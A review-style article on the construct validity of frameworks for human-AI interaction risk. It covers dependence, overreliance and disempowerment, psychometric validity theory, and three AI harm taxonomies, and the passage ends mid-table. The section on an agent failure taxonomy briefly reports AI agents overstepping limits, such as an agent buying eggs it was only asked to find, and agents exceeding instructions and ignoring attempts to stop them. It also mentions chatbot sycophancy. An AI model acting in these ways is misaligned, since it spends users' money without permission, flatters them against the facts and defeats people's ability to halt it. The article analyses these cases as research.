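# Construct validity of frameworks for human-AI interaction risk

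## What risk frameworks are and what construct validity means

Human-AI interaction risk is the risk that people are harmed through the way they use AI systems such as chatbots. Someone may act on a wrong answer, lose a skill because they stop practising it, or come to believe something false because a chatbot kept agreeing with it. A framework is any set of categories or concepts for describing this risk, and researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, psychiatry and AI safety have proposed many. Some are questionnaires, and others are lists or rules for labelling transcripts.

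Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a measure or category represents what it is named for. The term arose in psychological testing because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Dependence on AI cannot be observed directly either. A researcher can count a person's messages to a chatbot, or ask how the person feels without it, but has to infer from such signs whether the person is dependent, and the inference may be wrong.

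### One user, several labels

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people aged 18 to 25 in the United States who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed, somewhat or strongly, that they were dependent on chatbots, and the typical member of that group used them several times a day. One of the group, D116, reported feeling a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and having to talk to one to feel better when a big emotion such as anxiety came up.

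What D116 describes has at least four names. D116 accepted one of them, "dependence". Researchers mostly model dependence on addiction, which involves excessive use and distress when access is lost, so before applying the term one would want to know what happens when D116 cannot reach a chatbot.

Overreliance is a separate concern. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting wrong outputs or by delegating decisions inappropriately. The paper treats overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. D116's two remarks don't establish whether overreliance has happened, because that depends on how good the advice was and which decisions D116 handed over.

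The remark about anxiety might suggest attachment, an emotional bond with the system. It might also describe someone who uses a chatbot to calm down, as others use a breathing exercise, and feels no fondness for it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) hold that attachment is not a problem in itself. They reserve the term "emotional overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

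The fourth candidate is disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. They distinguish this from deference, as when children defer to parents or adults willingly hand over authority. D116 could therefore consult a chatbot before every decision without being disempowered, as long as D116's beliefs stayed accurate and D116 would stand by the decisions.

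Several labels can also apply at once. Sharma and colleagues rate each conversation separately for attachment, "reliance and dependency", "authority projection" (treating the AI as an authority) and the user's vulnerability, on a scale from none to severe. They also rate the potential for disempowerment. Their scale counts habitual checking as mild dependency and difficulty functioning without the AI as moderate, so D116 could be rated either way. Regularly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions would add a rating for disempowerment potential. Whether these ratings measure several attributes or the same one several times is an empirical question.

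### Four kinds of framework

A list of harms sets out what can go wrong, often grouped by domain or by who is harmed. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, tabulate the effects of overreliance by domain. Under healthcare, they list a doctor following an incorrect AI diagnosis as a short-term effect and the decline of diagnostic skill as a long-term one. Anyone who draws up such a list must assume that its categories cover the relevant harms and can be told apart, but need not assume anything about how much of any attribute a particular person has.

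A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from indicators because they cannot observe it directly. When the construct is measured in people, researchers use questionnaire scores to rank them by how much of it they have. The Generative AI Dependency Scale is one such questionnaire. Its developers ran six studies with 1,333 participants, according to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026).

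Coding schemes apply to conversations or to AI behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues defined 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance, with separate codes for relational harm, meaning adverse consequences that arise within or through the relationship with the AI. Five annotators applied the behaviour codes to 114 conversations from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. At least one behaviour occurred in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm in 10.5%. The researchers could see this gap only because their definitions of the behaviours did not include harm. Other schemes code the AI's outputs. Sycophancy, for example, is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts warrant, and its definition does not depend on how the user feels.

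The most ambitious kind is the proposed syndrome. Somebody who proposes one claims that certain symptoms occur together in the same people, and usually suggests that they share a cause or course. "AI psychosis" and "AI addiction" are current examples. Milton and colleagues describe a growing literature that applies the criteria for substance use disorder to chatbot use, and they repeat other researchers' warning that this may pathologize ordinary habits.

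Many frameworks mix these kinds, and evidence for one part is not evidence for another. Annotators might agree perfectly on which messages express distress at an AI's absence, but their agreement would not show that the people who wrote those messages share a lasting trait, let alone have a disorder.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

Trafimow (2022), in *Construct Validity*, points out that constructs carry surplus meaning. The word "attitude", for example, means more than all the techniques so far invented for measuring attitudes. Similarly, D116's answers are indicators of dependence, as a usage log or a friend's report would be, but none of these is the dependence itself. An operationalization of a construct is the particular set of items, codes or tests that researchers choose to measure it.

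Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across items, occasions or raters. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* notes that no examinee is completely consistent and that subjective scoring adds further error. Reliability is easier to obtain than validity. A program that counts D116's messages per week is almost perfectly reliable because it returns the same number every time it runs on the same log, but that number may reflect D116's job more than any dependence.

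Validity concerns what the number means. A measure can miss its construct by leaving something out, which specialists call construct underrepresentation, or by picking up something extraneous, which they call construct-irrelevant variance. A dependence questionnaire made up entirely of items about emotional distress would leave out the delegation of decisions, which Milton's participants put near the centre of the matter. One on which general enthusiasm for technology raised the score would pick up something that does not belong. In both cases the fault lies in the interpretation, since the same scores might serve perfectly well under another name. (Theorists disagree about whether validity ultimately depends on a real attribute causing the scores or on the quality of the argument for an interpretation.)

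### Cronbach and Meehl's network

An employer can check an aptitude test against how well people later do the job. An anxiety test has no comparable standard to be checked against, because even a psychiatrist's rating is inferred from signs. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, psychologists who had helped write the American Psychological Association's recommendations on tests, proposed a way to validate tests that lack such a standard.

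Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that saying what a thing is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network; "nomological" means "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). A law may relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, or constructs to each other, and it may be only statistical. At least some of the laws must involve observables for the construct to have a place in science. A new construct is justified if it yields predictions that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to make the same predictions. This rule is demanding for a new term like AI dependence. If frequency of use and ordinary anxiety already predicted everything that a dependence score predicts, the score would add no predictive information.

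Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation can be used for prediction without any interpretation. But the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and average scores fall in the expected order across psychiatric groups. The near absence of correlation with social class, vocational aim or values is equally important evidence, because it makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

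Such a pattern can't be reduced to one number, but it can set limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose that "creativity" means something independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then .60², or 36%, is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

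A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory around the construct is wrong, or the study tested either one poorly. Milton and colleagues encountered such a failure when their 74 self-described dependent users scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every existing dependence measure in the study. The scales may miss what dependence on a general-purpose chatbot is like, or young people may use the everyday word for something milder than the clinical theory describes. Another possibility is that the comparison was weak, since it relied on one self-rating with a cut-off at "somewhat agree", and only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, where one would look for emotional dependence.

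The correlations suggest a mixture of these. Answers to the dependence items that Milton and colleagues report as significant correlated between .39 and .50 with self-described dependence. The scales and the self-descriptions therefore rank people in a roughly similar order, and differ mostly on where dependence begins. This agreement may be somewhat inflated because each participant gave both sets of answers in the same questionnaire, an effect psychologists call shared method variance.

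Schimmack concludes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers build a nomological network.

### Five sources of evidence

The usual guide to what counts as validity evidence is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement have published together since 1966. The 2014 edition, included in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access files*, groups this evidence under five sources that all contribute to a single judgment about a given interpretation for a given use. Terms such as convergent validity (agreement between different measures of one construct) and discriminant validity (evidence that measures of different constructs are distinguishable) are in effect names for kinds of evidence, and which kinds matter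 depends on what somebody wants to conclude.

Evidence from content comes from comparing a test's tasks or items with the definition of what it is meant to measure. For tests of AI systems, that definition is often the weak point. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring language models. About 78% included a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". A harmlessness benchmark may cover one definition thoroughly and leave out most of what another includes.

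Response processes are what people or raters do when they produce the data. Nguyen and colleagues excluded 41 transcripts that consisted solely of role-play. A user who types "I can't live without you" in the voice of a fictional character is writing a story, and a rater who coded the line as emotional overreliance would misread how it was produced.

Internal structure is the pattern of relations among the parts of a measure. In developing the Generative AI Dependency Scale, researchers found three factors, one of them cognitive preoccupation. If dependency has three parts, items from the same part should correlate more strongly than items from different parts, and anyone with the data can check this.

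Evidence about a measure's relations to other variables covers most of what Cronbach and Meehl meant by construct validity. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a study in which McGrath and colleagues cut a 12-item scale of trust in automation to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. The experimental result is stronger evidence because it shows that scores respond to a change the researchers made. The link to intention is weaker evidence because people may not act on their intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, whatever their level of trust.

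Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment rose with the severity of users' attachment and dependency, as they had expected. This evidence for construct validity is more doubtful because the same language model rated all of these from the same transcripts, so some of the association may come from how that model rates.

The last source, consequences, is easy to misuse. A bad outcome counts against a measure's validity only when it can be traced to a fault in the measurement. Milton and colleagues observe that current legislation on companion chatbots focuses on long sessions as a sign of problematic use. In their data, how often people used chatbots and how much their use had grown distinguished self-described dependent users from the rest, but session length did not. A company that flagged users by session length could miss someone like D116, who returns many times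 a day for a few minutes at a time. That would count against the measure, because the poor indicator caused the miss. Annoyance among correctly flagged users would be a drawback to weigh, but not evidence against the measure.

### Why a good factor structure is not enough

Papers that introduce a new scale often use factor analysis, a technique for finding a small number of underlying variables that could account for the correlations among many items. When the items fall into clear groups, the developers tend to claim that the scale has construct validity. Trafimow thinks, for good reasons, that this is plainly a mistake.

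A factor is a mathematical summary of correlations, and the researcher chooses its name. Answers to the questionnaire items "I open a chatbot every morning", "I would struggle to finish my work without a chatbot" and "I consult a chatbot before important choices" would very probably correlate and yield one clear factor. A software developer whose employer requires AI tools would score high on it, and so would D116. The researcher cannot tell from the analysis whether the factor reflects dependence, job type or a habit of agreeing with statements. Cronbach and Meehl cite a similar problem in a real test of reasoning about data, whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

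They also imagine an investigator who gives people seven tests of "intellect" and finds that four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, share a large factor. The investigator decides that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Later findings fit this interpretation, as people with low scores have trouble expressing ideas and misread complex directions. Then a puzzle with coloured blocks, explained entirely in mime, turns out to load strongly on the same factor, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation. Each time, evidence from outside the original analysis changed the interpretation.

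High internal consistency can even be a bad sign. Five rewordings of one question will produce consistent answers but cover very little of the construct. If a theory predicts which factors should appear, finding them is a good start, but researchers still have to show how the scale relates to other measures, experimental results and later behaviour. Trafimow's example of a well-supported measure is the Beck Depression Inventory, which is based on a theory of negative thinking and has had its relations with other variables tested in hundreds of articles, but is still criticised for relying on self-report. No scale of AI dependence has existed long enough to have comparable evidence behind it.

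### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Two naming errors recur throughout this literature. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names do. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the first to Thorndike in 1904 and the second to Kelley in 1927, whose example was "intelligence" and "achievement". It attributes both to loose connections between theories and how researchers put them into practice.

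The term "overreliance" can lead to the jingle fallacy because it is used for different problems. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. This is overreliance in their sense, and it requires no emotional involvement. Emotional overreliance, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, could arise with a chatbot that never stated a falsehood. If a study found that warnings about errors reduced one kind of overreliance, that would give little reason to expect them to reduce the other.

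The jangle fallacy is harder to catch, because researchers who introduce a new term usually explain how it differs from older ones. Sharma and colleagues describe users who come to need an AI to function well in daily life. Ibrahim and colleagues describe "overdependence", a pattern of substituting algorithmic processes for one's own judgment and learning. Milton's participants speak of delegating their thinking. These may be three attributes or much the same one. If they are much the same, three groups of researchers are accumulating evidence that nobody combines.

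Psychology as a whole has this problem. *A Fragmented Field*, an analysis of 30 years of American Psychological Association databases, found that thousands of new constructs and measures appear each year, that most are used very few times, and that fragmentation is increasing. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes using language models to place constructs in a shared semantic space, where overlapping ones appear close together. This should help identify possible duplicates, but constructs with similar definitions can still pick out different people. Finding out whether "overdependence" and "dependency" do so requires measuring both in the same users.

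## Stating what a framework claims, and judging lists of harms

Suppose a chatbot company adopts the category "dependence". The support staff may want it only so that they can file similar complaints together and find them later. The company's researchers may claim to measure a trait with it, and to show that D116, the young user who felt a need to consult a chatbot before making a decision, has more of it than most people. A psychiatrist might claim that dependent users are a natural kind, meaning a group whose features occur together for a reason that does not depend on how anyone labels them. The designers may only need to decide who should see a reminder to take a break.

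Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The folder may work well even though it holds several unrelated problems. A questionnaire may accurately rank people on a trait that varies smoothly, as height does, even if dependent people don't form a distinct group. And the reminder may help high scorers because they use the product a lot, whatever the questionnaire measures. So nobody can say whether "dependence" is valid without knowing which claim is meant.

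### Person, conversation, incident or AI model

The claim also needs to specify a unit, because the share of conversations that show a behaviour can differ from the share of users who show it. Nguyen and colleagues reported emotional overreliance as a share of conversations. If ten users had 100 conversations in total, and the behaviour appeared in all 91 conversations of one user and in no others, it would occur in 91% of conversations but only 10% of users.

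When the unit is an incident, the database includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify public reports of failures involving AI agents (systems that take actions for a user) and warn that these reports may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. When the unit is an AI model, as in a test for sycophancy, the score describes how the model responds to a set of prompts, and the test doesn't need to involve a user.

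Researchers on AI ethics have mostly measured models. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the benchmark review of nearly the same title, collected 791 measures and found that 57.3% assessed the model, while 25.4% assessed the interaction between users and outputs. It borrows safety engineering's distinction between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and a harm, which is an adverse experience that somebody actually has. For example, a model that flatters people is a hazard, and someone who quits a job because the model praised a hopeless business plan has been harmed. A list that mixes hazards and harms will count some events twice and others before they have happened.

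### Four accounts of what validity requires

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold the strictest view of measurement. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations with other variables, which Cronbach and Meehl emphasise, are at best evidence for this. Borsboom and colleagues want an explanation of how the attribute produces the answers. In one of their examples, children predict which way a balance will tip. Developmental theory specifies the rule that a child at each stage follows, and therefore which problems the child will get wrong. A comparable theory of AI dependence would have to explain how dependence leads a person to tick "agree" after reading "I would feel lost without my chatbot".

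Under this account, researchers still have to rely on the same indirect evidence as before, because they cannot observe the attribute directly to see whether it exists. The definition specifies what they need to establish but not how to tell when they have established it. Meeting the definition is still the right goal if the claim is about a trait.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) proposes writing out each inference between the raw answers and the conclusion somebody wants to draw, then testing the doubtful ones. For the break reminder, the designers would assume that the answers were scored correctly, that similar items or another week would give similar scores, and that the scores correspond to behaviour outside the questionnaire. They would also assume that people above the cut-off are better off for seeing the reminder, which only an experiment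 can settle.

This approach is practical, but it requires little evidence from people who claim little. The designers could show that high scorers benefit from reminders without ever finding out whether the score is related to dependence. The word "dependence" would still be on the company's dashboard, where others could misread it. The designers can fix this by treating the name as part of the claim and either supporting it or changing it.

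In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) call a diagnosis valid only if it has a natural boundary. This means either that cases intermediate between the disorder and its neighbours are rare (a "zone of rarity"), or that people with the disorder differ qualitatively from others at some more basic level, for example in their chromosomes. A diagnosis has utility if it provides nontrivial information about the likely course of the illness, the response to treatment, or biological and social correlates. Utility comes in degrees and varies with the setting. They thought that many psychiatric diagnoses were useful but that few had been shown to be valid. On this view, clinicians could find a label such as "AI psychosis" useful without having discovered a disease.

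Their standard for validity is probably too strict. High blood pressure causes strokes even though no zone of rarity separates it from normal blood pressure. A gap in the scores can also be an artefact of the questionnaire. If only severely affected people agree with any of the items, everyone else gets the lowest score and the two groups look separate.

*Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, so a kind need not have sharp boundaries. Biological species are the usual example. Common descent and interbreeding keep the members of a species alike, although an individual may lack almost any given typical feature. Dependence on chatbots might be such a kind if relief from anxiety led people to use a chatbot more, heavier use left them with less practice at coping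 alone, and the lack of practice made them more anxious without it. This loop would explain why heavy use, distress and delegated decisions occur in the same people. If it exists, an intervention that breaks one link should weaken the others.

Craver (2009) raises the most serious difficulty for this view in *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds*, arguing that investigators' purposes partly determine where one mechanism ends and the next begins. A researcher could treat lonely users and anxious users as having one mechanism (seeking relief) or two, and would identify one kind of dependence or two accordingly.

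These accounts conflict less when each is applied to the type of claim it suits. Borsboom's standard suits claims about measuring traits, and Boyd's suits claims about kinds. Kane's standard suits decisions, as does the utility half of Kendell and Jablensky's. None of them was designed to judge a list of harms.

### Reflective and formative models

Most questionnaires assume a reflective model, in which the construct causes the answers. For item *i*,

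xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the answer, η is the construct, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly the construct affects that answer, and εᵢ is everything else that affects it. If the variables are standardized and the εs are unrelated to each other and to η, two items will correlate at λᵢλⱼ. Items with loadings of .7 and .6 should correlate at .42. They have to correlate because they share a cause, and factor analysis looks for exactly this. If a researcher drops one good item, the measurement becomes a little less precise but the construct stays the same.

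In a formative model the components make up the construct:

C = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Here C is the composite, the γs are weights, and ζ is whatever the listed components leave out. The total harm that a company's chatbot does to its users would be such a composite, with privacy loss as one component and emotional harm as another. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users have their chat logs leaked, 50 suffer emotionally from their conversations, and 5 are in both groups. Five is the overlap expected by chance, so the two harms have zero correlation, but 145 people were still harmed. Factor analysis would show no common factor behind the two variables, and a researcher who dropped one of them for failing to load on a factor would leave a real harm out of the total.

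Bollen and Lennox (1991) argue in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement* that indicators that form a construct need not correlate, and that leaving one out changes what the construct means. But Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, argues that such formative models are not a workable form of measurement and that researchers should treat the components as constructs in their own right. Weighting the components is a large part of the problem, because data on leaks and distress can't show how many leaked chat logs equal one breakdown. If a researcher estimates the weights by predicting some outcome, such as whether people cancel their subscriptions, choosing a different outcome will change the weights and therefore the meaning of the composite.

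Lists of harms mostly escape this objection because nobody has to add the harms up. Sorting cases into categories requires no weights.

Requiring coders to put each case in exactly one category can also mislead anyone who runs a factor analysis on the results. Because choosing one category rules out the rest, the categories correlate negatively however the harms themselves are related. If two categories hold proportions p and q of the cases, the correlation between them is −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))). With shares of 20% and 30%, it is about −.33, and in a list of only two categories it is always −1.

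A single entry on a list of harms can still be a trait. If the list includes "dependence" and somebody uses that entry to score people, the scores need the same evidence as any other trait measure.

### Tests that suit a list

The most often cited criteria for taxonomies come from information systems research. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions on each of which every object has exactly one characteristic. Developers first state the taxonomy's purpose, then revise its categories, working sometimes from concepts and sometimes from cases, until certain conditions are met. For example, they must have examined all the objects or a representative sample, every category must contain at least one object, and the last round of revision must not have added, merged or split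 any categories. The taxonomy should also be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

These conditions mainly help developers decide when to stop. *Because Your Taxonomy Is Worth IT* (Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch, 2019) and *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch and colleagues, 2022) give more attention to evaluating a finished taxonomy, including who should do it and how. Evaluation matters because categories that are obvious to their developers may confuse other people.

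For a list of harms, five tests are worth running:

- coverage, or whether every relevant case has a place
- exclusivity, or whether a case has only one place, if the list is supposed to work that way
- whether different people code the same case alike
- stability, or whether new cases fit without changes to the list
- whether the list does its job better than a rival list would

A list with the single category "harm" passes the first four tests perfectly, because any case fits, coders never disagree, and new cases never force a revision. But such a list is useless, so the comparison with a rival is also necessary.

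### How three lists were built

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other people have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, searched the literature and consulted experts to find general classifications of AI risk, and extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the same number of frameworks and "over 1700" risks. To sort the risks, the researchers started with an existing taxonomy for language models and changed it wherever a risk did not fit, which produced seven domains and 24 subdomains. A separate causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

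One of the seven domains is human-computer interaction. It has two subdomains, "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy".

HARM66+ comes from the ethics of cybersecurity. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) sorts its 66 types of harm into 11 categories. Six categories cover harms to individual people, such as psychological or financial harm. The other five cover harms to larger systems, including infrastructure, companies and the environment. Khan and Prithula drew on earlier lists and on 11 ethical theories.

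Wang and colleagues derived their categories from reported incidents. They searched 3,754 records from two public incident databases for cases involving agents and checked each candidate against its news sources, which left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had gone wrong in 200 of these, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. The resulting 12 "failure modes" fall into three stages: during an interaction, after something has gone wrong, and over time. One failure mode from the first stage is "boundary violation", as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

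### Coverage

Slattery and colleagues placed 1,506 of their 1,725 risks, or 87%, in a domain. This result is little help in judging whether the list has gaps, because the researchers kept changing the categories until the risks fitted, and the 13% they could not place lacked detail or did not fit their definition of a risk.

The search is a more likely source of gaps. The researchers excluded documents devoted to a single category of risk, so a taxonomy dealing only with emotional dependence on chatbots would not have qualified. The Repository's entries on human-computer interaction therefore come from general frameworks that happen to mention it. In the 2025 version of the preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), that domain accounted for 7% of the risks and appeared in 49% of the documents. These percentages count mentions in the literature and don't show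 how often or how badly people are harmed, since the database records neither likelihood nor severity.

Khan and Prithula report that HARM66+ covers the harms in more than 1,500 AI incidents, 13 categories of social risk from a large literature review, and the futures imagined in 16 major works of science fiction. They do not describe any coders or difficult cases. A broad list can also pass this test easily, since "mental health harm" can include nearly any distress that a chatbot could cause.

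Wang and colleagues ran a better check. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 records their search had not picked up, and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing modes. This is evidence that the modes cover the overlooked incidents, but the number is small. If one in eight of those incidents needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The sample also implies that the search missed roughly 230 relevant incidents, so the 695 are perhaps three quarters of those in the two databases. Neither result covers incidents that nobody reported.

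### Exclusivity

The preprint, citing Nickerson and colleagues, criticizes existing risk taxonomies for lacking mutual exclusivity, among other faults. The Repository's developers acknowledge that its domains are not mutually exclusive either. They put each risk in the single most relevant category, so the size of a category depends partly on where reviewers placed risks that fit more than one.

The categories overlap considerably in the domain that matters most here. The definition of "overreliance and unsafe use" includes treating an AI as human, trusting it, relying on it and becoming emotionally or materially dependent on it, and adds that overreliance can compromise autonomy. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes delegating key decisions to AI. A risk described in D116's words, needing a chatbot before making a decision, could go in either category. The preprint mentions sycophancy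 in the misinformation domain, as something that training can encourage and that leads to false outputs. Someone using the Repository to find everything about chatbots that agree too much would have to look in at least two domains.

The causal taxonomy does enforce exclusive categories, but it has no separate category for interaction risks. The 2026 article codes the cause of each risk as "human", "AI" or "other", and "other" combines risks that arise from human-AI interaction with risks whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. "Other" contains 21% of the coded risks, but we can't tell from that figure how many arise from interaction.

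Khan and Prithula designed HARM66+ to have exclusive categories and tested it with what they call a normative non-reducibility test. They considered a category orthogonal to the others if removing it would leave some ethically important harms that the remaining categories could not express without loss of moral meaning. All the categories passed the test.

The test can show that no category is redundant, but not that the categories don't overlap. Even the finding that none is redundant rests on the judgment of whoever decides when moral meaning has been lost. Suppose a list has two categories, "harm to health" and "harm to children". Without the first, the list has no place for an adult's illness, and without the second, it has no place for a child's lost schooling. Both categories pass, yet a sick child belongs in both. HARM66+ has entries that seem to overlap in this way. "Cognitive and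 psychological tech harm" is among the harms to larger systems, while "cognitive manipulation and behavioral control" is among the harms to individuals. Job loss also appears on one side and "workforce and employment harm" on the other. Khan and Prithula might reply that the victim differs, but then a coder needs a rule for an event that hurts both a worker and a workforce.

They also rated how directly each of the 11 ethical theories condemns each category, and report strong or moderate consensus for every category, with very small p-values. These p-values are weak evidence, because the t-statistics match a test of whether the average rating exceeds zero, the score for a neutral theory. None of the 121 ratings was neutral, so the result would have been significant almost regardless of how the theories differed. Even if the theories do agree that every category is wrong, that is not evidence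 that the categories are distinct from one another.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing an incident to have several modes. Their counts add up to 1,142 codes for 695 incidents, or about 1.6 each. Allowing several modes makes sense for failures that happen in steps, where an agent might first exceed its instructions and then ignore an attempt to stop it, but it means the totals for different modes cannot be compared as shares of a whole.

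### Consistent coding and stability

Of the three lists, only the agent taxonomy comes with a substantial test of whether coders agree. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect), ranged from .74 for "accumulated behavioral drift" to .93 for "unclear agent role". These values are high, but the coders had developed the codebook together and might have shared understandings that it doesn't state. People using only the written definitions could well agree less.

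Agreement between coders also doesn't show that a category describes a single phenomenon. The two coders reached .81 on "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency", which covers 54 incidents. In one, a 14-year-old died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI companion. In another, a Tesla driver, after months of using Autopilot, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his final trip. Coders can easily recognize both as dependence, but the mechanisms seem to have little in common, and Wang and colleagues observe that greater autonomy affects the two forms differently. On Boyd's account, this would be a reason to split the category, though it may be fine as a heading in an incident database.

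There is much less evidence on the Repository. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. The researchers report that two people agreed on 21 of 23 records, but this agreement was about which papers to screen in, not how to code the risks. They say they have not done a formal validation study and that coders from outside the team should test the categories.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small early test of how consistently people classify incidents. The tracker uses a language model to apply the Repository's categories to reported incidents, about 1,600 of them according to the Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. In the pilot, two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. With so few, changing one label moves the agreement on domains by ten percentage points,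 so the pilot cannot show much about the domains. For the severity of harm, where each incident received ten ratings, the reviewers' agreement was only .31 on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. The pilot also used news reports, and reviewers who can sort those consistently might still struggle with one-line descriptions of hypothetical risks, or the reverse.

The Repository looks better on stability. It began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records three expansions since then. The seven domains stayed the same, and the number of subdomains rose from the 23 listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) to 24. Few lists of AI harms have taken in so much new material with so little change. This counts for somewhat less because the same team maintained the list and coded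 the additions, and because new risks fit easily into broad categories.

Khan and Prithula intend the upper levels of HARM66+ to be stable, but this intention doesn't show that they are. Wang and colleagues go further and describe the situation they consider most likely to require a new mode in their taxonomy, in which agents act for parties with conflicting interests, as when one agent buys and another sells. None of their incidents involved this situation. They also point out that 453 of their 695 incidents involved low autonomy, and that a corpus with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

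### Usefulness against a rival list

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that a product team go through the 12 modes before releasing an agent. Neither reports an experiment that gave one set of reviewers its own list and another set a competing list, then compared what they caught. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Both sets of reviewers could review the same twenty product designs, some with known faults, and the researchers could count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent.

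The egg purchase suggests which framework might suit which user. HARM66+ would classify it as a loss of money, which could help someone deciding on compensation. The Repository might place it under loss of human agency or lack of capability, and either category would connect it to a wider literature. The agent taxonomy is probably the most useful of the three for a designer, because "boundary violation" points most directly to a remedy: an agent restricted to reporting prices could not have bought the eggs. An insurer might well prefer HARM66+.

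All three lists are of limited help with D116. They provide categories for the case, but a researcher who wants to know whether D116 is dependent, and how much, needs a definition of dependence and questions that match it.

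## Comparing definitions with questionnaire items in research on AI dependence

A researcher can check whether a questionnaire matches its definition before collecting any data. The researcher first writes down the definition and breaks it into parts, then reads each item without looking at the name of the scale and notes what a person who agrees with it is admitting. Comparing the two lists shows which parts of the definition the items leave out and what the items include that the definition does not. Items borrowed from a scale for something else, such as smartphones, may suit that subject better than AI.

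*Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* defines dependence on generative AI as uncontrollable overuse that results in technological dependence and then harms the person's daily life and well-being. The reference to technological dependence is circular, which leaves loss of control and harm as the topics for questionnaire items.

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, quote six items that Long, Wang and Zhang used to measure AI dependence in college students. They could be sorted like this:

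| Item | What it asks about | Who might agree without being harmed |
|---|---|---|
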